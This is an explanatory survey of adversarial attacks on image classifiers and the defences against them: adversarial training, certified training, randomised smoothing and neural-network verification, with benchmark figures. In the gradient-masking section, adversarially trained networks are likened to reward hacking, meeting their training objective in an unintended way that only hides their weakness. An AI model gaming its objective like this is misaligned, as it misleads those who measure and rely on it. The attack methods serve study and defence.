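The network trained on adversarial examples was nearly as accurate against one-step attacks as on clean images. It was still almost as weak as before against attacks that take many small steps, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary network against one of these, the basic iterative attack. Kurakin and his co-authors also tried training on iterative examples, which took far more computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

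Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network could do better on adversarial examples than on ordinary pictures. When they used the fast gradient sign method for both training and testing, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images but 88.7% on images whose pixel values were altered by up to 8 levels. They called this label leaking. This method uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took many steps. They therefore advised testers to avoid one-step attacks that use the true label.

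*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the true labels. Its alternative explanation is that after one-step training, a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it, which makes the image easier to classify.

### How one-step training hides the gradient

Goodfellow and Papernot had noticed by February 2017 that adversarial training, like distillation, accidentally masked gradients. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how this happens when the training examples come from a one-step attack. Training lowers the network's loss on those examples, either by making it classify every nearby image correctly or by changing its gradient so that the attack produces harmless examples.

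Suppose that raising one pixel by 8 levels would fool a network, and lowering it would not. Training could correct the error, or it could instead create a small dip in the loss near the original image, so that the loss falls at first as the pixel gets brighter and then rises steeply. The one-step attack uses the slope at the original image, so it would darken the pixel, which doesn't fool the network. The training loss is low in both cases, but in the second, raising the pixel by 8 levels still fools the network.

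Tramèr's team found this pattern in Kurakin's trained Inception v3, which misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images. With a budget of 16 levels, the one-step attack raised the error rate only to 26.6%, while examples made for three ordinary networks raised it to 35% to 36%. The team then added a random step of half the budget before the attack computed its one gradient, and the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random step raised it only to 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

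A distilled network's gradients vanish, but the adversarially trained Inception v3 had larger gradients on average than an ordinary network. They gave the attacker a poor direction because the loss curved sharply around each image. Tramèr and colleagues compared the effect to reward hacking, since the network met its formal objective in a way its designers had not intended.

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks whose weights are fixed, so the network in training can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this cut the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. An attacker with the network's weights could still fool it by taking many steps.

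*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how the masking develops. Early in one-step training, the fast gradient sign method raises the loss about as much as PGD does, but a large gap opens later. When the training uses PGD, the gap stays small throughout.

### The min–max problem

PGD training follows from a formula that states what a defender wants:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

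- S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for example all those with a max norm of at most ε, and δ is one of them.
- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered image, measured against the original label.
- "Max over δ in S" picks the perturbation that does the most damage to the network with its current weights. This is the attacker's problem.
- E is the average over images and their labels. In practice, it is an average over the training set.
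- "Min over θ" looks for the weights that make this average as low as possible. This is the defender's problem.

In *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015), Shaham, Yamada and Negahban took the formula from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that plans for the worst case within a stated range of uncertainty. Huang, Xu and colleagues studied a version of the formula the same year. Finding the exact worst perturbation is intractable, so Shaham's team took one gradient step on each image to increase the loss, then one on the weights to reduce it. They expected this to double the training time. When the max-norm of the perturbation is limited, their step on the image is the fast gradient sign method, so it has that method's weakness.

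Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed to one result that should have raised suspicion. Shaham's team, testing only with the one-step attack, had reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate.

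Mądry's team made a more serious attempt at the attacker's problem. Their training loop works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, choose a random starting point within the budget and take several PGD steps to raise the loss, with the weights held fixed.
3. Change the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations for the new weights.

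PGD might stop at a perturbation that is far from the worst one. To check, the team ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but these caused very similar losses. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that rare, worse perturbations might exist.

The third step also needs a justification, because changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst, so lowering the loss on the old one might not lower the maximum. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that it does lower the maximum for smooth functions, as long as the perturbation really was the worst and the change in the weights is small. Neural networks with ReLUs are not smooth, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the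 training loss fell steadily in practice.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the finished network's accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
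| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinary network | 86.0% |

Unlike Kurakin's network, this one kept much of its accuracy against many-step attacks. Attacks built using only an ordinarily trained substitute network had almost no effect on it. Under the strongest attack, it still misclassified more than half of the images, and its accuracy on unaltered images was about 8 points below the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training. Mądry's team called the result "still far from satisfactory".

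Network size also mattered. On MNIST, very small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits assigned every image to the same class under PGD training. This supports Kurakin's guess about larger networks, since a boundary that stays some distance from every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

The MNIST results looked much better, with 89.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. But MNIST is unusually easy to defend. Tramèr's team pointed out that rounding every pixel to black or white produces a similarly robust classifier with no adversarial training. An attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 or lower a white one only to 0.7, and rounding restores both to their original values. Photographs have too many intermediate shades for this to work.

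### The best results so far

Researchers now usually use AutoAttack to compare robust networks. Croce and Hein combined four attacks in it: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses no gradients. The tester has no settings to choose, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built its leaderboard around this test because testing errors had made real progress hard to identify.

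The RobustBench leaderboard also records each network's lowest accuracy under any known attack. For example, the MeanSparse network scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduces this to 73.10%. It therefore ranked second in April 2026, behind a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

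The table compares the accuracy of leading robust networks with the highest clean accuracy in the reference lists that Bunzel compiled for *VanillaBench* in July 2026.

| Dataset | Budget (max norm) | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Best clean accuracy of any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
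| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.3% | 79.7% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-100 result is also from RobustBench. The ImageNet figures are for Swin-L, one of the strongest robust networks for that dataset, and come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). They are based on a sample of 1,000 images, so the robust accuracy could be off by about 3 points either way. ImageNet looks easier than CIFAR-100 partly because the attacks on it are allowed only half the perturbation budget.

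On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 74% in 2024. The real gain may be slightly larger, because the 2024 figure was measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than the one Mądry's team used in 2017. Progress then seems to have stalled. Bartoldson's 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026, and Bunzel's July survey of the leaderboard included no CIFAR-10 network published after 2024.

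### Would more computing power solve it?

Bartoldson's team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wanted to know whether robust accuracy was low only because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, produced by image generators of varying quality. For perfect artificial images, their formula for the loss is

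L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two parts shrink towards zero, but E remains.

The formula showed that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, about a point higher. The record of 73.71% came from a larger network trained on 500 million images, mostly artificial. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because computing a ten-step attack for every image multiplies the computation per training step by about nine.

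The forecast was that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and that even matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. This forecast extends the trend to roughly a billion times more computation than the largest run used, and it assumes the same kind of network and training method. It is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 method would be a poor strategy, but weaker evidence for the exact ceiling.

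To test whether people could do better, Bartoldson and colleagues then had three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

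Assuming people would have classified all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The comparison probably favors people, because the attack targeted the network rather than them. The team also noted that there were few participants, all of them researchers on the project.

The invalid images undermine the usual assumption that an 8/255 budget leaves the label unchanged. Some of the network's errors are reasonable answers to images that have really changed, so better training could not and should not remove them. But invalid images account for only 28% of its errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy to 79.49%, still far below the 96.46% estimated for people.

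### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Goodfellow's network became more accurate on clean digits after adversarial training, while Kurakin's lost less than a percentage point of accuracy and Mądry's lost about 8 points. Kurakin and his co-authors suggested that adversarial training regularises the network, which helps on a small dataset, where overfitting is the main problem, and hurts on a large one. The strength of the training attack probably matters too, since the two networks that lost little or no accuracy were trained only against one-step attacks.

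Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate a similar ordinary network would be. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 robust networks from RobustBench. On average, their clean accuracy was 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, 17.9 points below on ImageNet and 29.5 points below on CIFAR-100.

These gaps exaggerate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary network often has a better design. When robust networks were compared with published results for ordinary networks of the same design, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The gaps to the best ordinary network are also averages that include many older networks. The ten most robust networks for CIFAR-10 were 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one, about half the average for all the robust networks.

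Losing even 5.9 points of accuracy could be a serious drawback for a company that expects few attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with 99.5% accuracy misclassifies 1 clean image in 200, whereas Bartoldson's misclassifies about 1 in 16. Researchers still disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable.

### Changes the network was not trained on

Adversarial training gives some protection beyond the exact attack it uses. Mądry's networks did as well or better against max-norm changes smaller than those used in training, and the MNIST network also resisted fairly large changes measured in the L2 norm. However, its accuracy dropped sharply soon after max-norm changes exceeded the training limit of 0.3. Tramèr's team likewise warned that robustness within one kind of limit, even on a simple dataset like MNIST, does not extend to attacks that the training did not consider.

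The results are more encouraging for random perturbations. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven datasets, measuring how often a network's answer stayed correct under random perturbations and under deliberate attacks. In most cases, adversarial training improved accuracy under both, and did better on random perturbations than methods designed for them. The methods designed for random perturbations, however, kept more accuracy on unaltered inputs, and their results on the training data carried over better to new data.

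A robust network may still not recognise objects as people do. In November 2026, Reznik's team tested four robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator and an evolutionary search to find pictures that two of the networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

Each network's answers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it, where guessing would give 50%. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The design forces the four scores to average about 50%, because the two networks always disagree and exactly one of them matches each person's choice. But a network that responded to the pictures as people do could still have scored about 86% while the others scored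 less, and none came close.

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making them. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to human judgement.

These pictures were not slightly altered photographs, so the networks' mistakes on them do not contradict their RobustBench scores. Adversarial training teaches a network how to label images within a small distance of its training pictures, but does not directly teach it how to label other images.

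## Can a network be proved robust?

Testing alone can't rule out that a better attack would fool a network more often. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples made with Szegedy's method. The network seemed more robust when they attacked it again with the same method, but a different way of searching for adversarial examples showed no improvement.

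In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot suggested differential privacy as an example of a better kind of evidence. Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised algorithm can reveal about any one person in its data. This limit is proved without assumptions about what an attacker knows or can do, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

A network is robust at an image x, for a budget ε, if it gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reserve the word "verification" for methods that provide a provable guarantee, which excludes attacks and ordinary tests. A verifier can prove that a network is robust in this sense, find a counterexample (an adversarial example), or run out of time.

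### First attempts

Bastani and colleagues defined a network's robustness at an image as the max-norm distance to the nearest input with a different label. They wrote the whole network as a set of linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Solving these would give the distance exactly, but the "or"s made that intractable. Instead, they searched only the region around the image in which every ReLU stays on or off as it is at the image, because the network is linear there and a standard solver can handle it quickly. The nearest adversarial example in that region is real, but a closer one may lie outside it, so the method gives an estimate that can overstate robustness, not a guarantee.

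In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (October 2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues aimed for a guarantee. The user specifies a region around an image and a family of small manipulations. The method divides the region into a grid and searches it exhaustively, working forward through the network one layer at a time. If the specified manipulations can produce an adversarial example in the region, the search finds it. The guarantee covers only the manipulations the user specified.

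### Splitting units into cases

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) dealt directly with the two cases that each ReLU creates. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged ("on") or outputs zero ("off"). Once a verifier assumes a state for every unit, the network is linear and easy to check.

A tiny network, adapted from an example in their paper, shows how this works. It has one input x and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output y is their sum. Suppose that it answers "stop" when y is below 1.5 and "go" otherwise. The original input is 0, where y = 0 and the answer is "stop", and the attacker may move x anywhere between −1 and 1. Two units give four cases:

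| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible inputs | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The output never reaches 1.5, so no attack within the budget can change the answer.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. A general-purpose solver may have to consider all of them, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is always fast.

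Reluplex postpones the splitting by letting a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule and then trying to repair the violation. Suppose we ask whether the small network's output can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first unit's output to 0.5 while its input is still zero. To repair this, it raises the unit's input to 0.5, then x to 0.5, and lowers the second unit's input to −0.5. All the rules now hold, so the answer is yes, and neither unit had to be split. In larger networks, Reluplex splits a unit only after five attempts at repair. Splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the state of all the others.

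### Advice for avoiding a collision

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which the experimental version replaces with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Engineers had checked earlier versions of the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could pass such a test and still go wrong in an encounter that wasn't simulated.

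Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It also proved, for certain inputs, that small perturbations do not change the advice. Earlier verifiers could handle at most a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. But Reluplex was slow. Checking one property, about distant and slower aircraft, took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

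An aircraft encounter is unusually easy to specify, because an engineer can describe "the other aircraft is close and straight ahead" as ranges for five numbers. Nobody knows how to do this for "this picture contains a stop sign" with 150,000 pixel values, so verification of image networks is usually limited to small regions around particular photographs.

### Training with bounds

A verifier can avoid many of the cases by computing only an upper bound on the output. The simplest method computes an interval of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. In the small example, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, because the method allows both units to reach 1 together, although one is zero whenever the other is positive.

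A straight-line bound preserves this connection. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, which proves the claim without splitting into cases. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions accumulate and may again make the bound too loose.

Researchers then built such bounds into training. In the min–max formula of adversarial training, the defender needs the worst loss within the budget, which lies between two values that a computer can find:

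loss found by an attack ≤ worst loss within the budget ≤ computed upper bound.

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacks it finds, but the worst possible attack may still cause a high loss. Certified training instead lowers a proven upper bound on the loss from any allowed attack, so the worst loss has to stay below that bound.

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network and used straight-line bounds to prove that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its test error above 5.8%. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used a different bound, for networks with one hidden layer, and proved a test error of at most 35% under the same limit on pixel changes.

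Robustness is much harder to prove for photographs. The table shows results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) for six networks whose training combined attacks with interval bounds. The benchmark's designer described the networks as state of the art. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proved that no change within the budget alters the label. "Undecided" is the share on which the verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

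| Dataset and budget (max norm) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

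Bartoldson's network has 93.68% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. Networks certified on the same dataset at the same perturbation size currently have less than half that robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy is 36 points lower. Faster verifiers would not close this gap, because the standard network's certified accuracy at 8/255 would rise only to 36.83% even if every undecided image turned out to be safe. The verifier matters more at 2/255, where the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

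### Randomised smoothing

The suggestion about differential privacy led to a method that works on much larger networks. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues added noise to limit how much a small change to the pixels could affect the output, much as differential privacy limits the effect of one person's record. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, gave the best possible guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise and the L2 norm.

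Their classifier makes many copies of an image, adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and gives the label that the underlying network assigns most often. Let p_A be the probability of that label for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change with an L2 norm smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve to its left. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If the vote is closer, at 60% to 40%, the radius falls to 0.13.

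The formula is based on the network that would be easiest to fool given only these two probabilities, which is one with a flat boundary between the two labels. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side of a flat boundary, the original image must be 2.326 standard deviations away from it, which is 1.16 when σ is 0.5. An attacker who moves the image that far toward the boundary reaches it, and the vote is tied. Any other boundary with the same probabilities requires at least as large a change.

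This argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size. However, nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Cohen's team estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower limit, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The sample size also restricts the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed about 1.9. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

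Although the method uses random noise, its guarantee covers every change within the radius. The random-perturbation scores that Zhang and colleagues compared measure only how often an answer stays the same, so a high score does not rule out an adversarial example nearby.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an L2 norm below 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by having an image generator remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labelled the picture. These figures are far higher than the max-norm results, but the L2 budget is small. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture moves each value by a third of a brightness level. The usual max-norm budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows L2 changes of up to about 6.1, twelve times as large.

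### What verifiers can handle now

Most leading verifiers now combine bounds with case splitting. They first compute a linear bound for the whole input region. If the bound is too loose, they split a unit or the input region into two cases, compute a tighter bound for each, and repeat until they have an answer or run out of time. The main ACAS Xu benchmark in the 2026 competition had 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools answered all of them.

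In 2025, the annual competition tested these methods on networks ranging from 275 parameters to 138 million (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the range was the same in 2026. The tool α,β-CROWN won both years. On the main track in 2026, it proved 1,982 claims, found counterexamples to 1,182 and left about 6% of the total unresolved.

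The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all the claims about the largest network, the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, though there were only 18. Some of these claims let the attacker change a single pixel, while others covered the whole picture. For two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 million to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 127 claims, refuted 33 and left 40 undecided. It proved slightly fewer, 123 of 200, for two vision transformers, even though they had at most 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers, and the attacker's budget was 1/255.

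Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. It received full marks in the competition, but this is weak evidence that the proofs are right. The benchmark's designers had mostly removed images for which an attack could find an adversarial example, so there would seldom be a counterexample to show that an answer of "robust" was wrong. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong.

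Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

Rounding is another source of error. A proof usually treats the network's values as exact real numbers, but the computer running the network rounds them, so its answer may differ very close to a boundary. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correctness. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

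### What a certificate leaves out

A proof that a network's label stays the same doesn't show that the label is correct. For example, a network that labels every picture a panda is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only test images that the network labels correctly. But a new picture from a car's camera comes without a correct label to check against, so the car's computer could certify that its answer is stable even when the answer is wrong.

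A certificate also covers only the changes in its specification. A guarantee for 8/255 in the max norm does not cover a sticker that turns a few pixels from black to white, or a small rotation that changes many pixels by more than 8 levels. Researchers can specify other changes, but the regions they can verify are often tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition involved a camera that moves or turns in a room. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 claims, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

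Regions are harder to define for language. Another benchmark took sentences from two datasets, one about whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human and the other about medical questions. Its designers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The best tools proved that a small classifier gave the right answer throughout 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A rewording that nobody had generated could still fall outside a box where the proof succeeded, and some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

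An image generator can define a wider range of pictures. A third benchmark combined a generator, which draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, with a network that estimates that distance. The verifier needs to search over only five numbers: the distance and four that control the surroundings. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 claims and refuted 12. The proofs cover only pictures the generator can draw, which may not include what a real camera would record.

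The specification can be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found that it could in 35 networks. They later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. The counterexamples led them to reconsider the rule, but the verifier won't produce counterexamples if a rule is too weak or nobody thought to write it.

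## Is the vulnerability unavoidable?

Goodfellow and Papernot left this question open in February 2017. They wrote that defending against adversarial examples might be "a theoretically hopeless endeavor", or that an optimal strategy might give the defender the advantage, as in cryptography, where someone who uses a good cipher correctly can send a message that no attacker can read. They thought the attacker has the advantage in physical conflict, because building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can withstand one.

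Researchers have since proved many theorems about the limits of defence. None settles the question for photographs, because nearly all assume a precise mathematical description of the data, which nobody has for photographs. The theorems do separate several possible obstacles. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable. A robust classifier might not exist, finding one might take too much training data or too much computation, or researchers might not have found the right algorithm yet.

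### No free lunch

A 1996 theorem shows that, averaged over all possible datasets, no learning algorithm does better than any other on new inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot explained that this doesn't imply all algorithms are equally easy to fool. The theorem assumes nothing about the problem, whereas research on adversarial examples assumes that a small change to an input leaves its correct label the same.

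Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proved a "no free lunch" theorem for attacks. Suppose that the best model of some kind, such as the best linear classifier, has an average loss of r on ordinary inputs. An attacker substitutes a different mix of inputs. The attack counts as effective if every model of that kind has a loss of at least r + α on the new mix. If an attacker is present with probability q, no model of that kind can have an expected loss below

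r + qα.

For example, suppose the best linear spam filter misclassifies 2% of ordinary messages, and every linear filter misclassifies at least 32% of the messages an attacker sends. If the attacker is present a tenth of the time, no linear filter can have an overall error rate below 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%, or 5%.

This result follows almost immediately from the definition of an effective attack, and Papernot and his co-authors left open when such attacks exist. They also proved that a richer kind of model can reduce the loss, and noted that nobody can fool a classifier that is right on every possible input. So accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle. They expected a conflict in practice because a richer model needs more data to avoid overfitting, and most datasets have a fixed size. But both theorems assume plentiful data, so they don't prove that the conflict arises when data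 is limited. The argument for that is informal.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A classifier had to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from their starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

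Errors can be this rare and still be close to almost every point. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. For large n, a single coordinate follows a nearly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Now suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors farthest from other points, on average, is a single cap around one pole. Since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, the cap starts at a height of 2.33/√n. A typical point has a height near zero, so its distance from the cap is about

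2.33/√n.

This distance is 0.10 when n is 500, and 0.006 when n is 150,528, the number of values in an ImageNet picture. Any other arrangement of the errors puts them closer. Greater accuracy increases the distance only slowly. To double it, the cap would have to start at 4.65 standard deviations, which means reducing the error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million. Gilmer's team trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the maximum distance for their error rates.

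The theorem places no limit on the robustness of a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is easy to build for this task. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that a program can compare a point's distance from the centre with a threshold. One of Gilmer's designs, whose hidden units square their inputs, learned to separate the spheres perfectly. When trained on only a million points, the same design still made no errors on 20 million random points, but the team showed that it had adversarial examples.

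Real images also vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can be farther from a typical image. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A classifier could therefore be about five times as robust on this measure without being any more accurate.

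Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that applies even to a classifier with no errors on ordinary images. They treated an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class of images, compared with images spread evenly over the whole cube. Provided the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, the chance that it either misclassifies a random image from the class or can be fooled by an L2 change of at most ε is at least

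1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

A class spread evenly over half of the cube has U = 2. For ε = 1, the formula gives at least 99.94%, even though a distance of 1 is small compared with the 388 between opposite corners of the cube for an ImageNet-sized picture.

However, photographs fill far less of the cube. At ε = 1, the guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 3,400, which an evenly spread class does if it fills less than 1/3,400 of the cube. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. If this similarity restricted each value to even a tenth of its range, photographs with 150,528 values would fill about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the cube. The theorem would then guarantee nothing even at ε = 10, where it covers evenly spread classes that fill as little as about 10⁻²⁷⁵ of the cube. The result is also weak for the max norm, which most experiments use.

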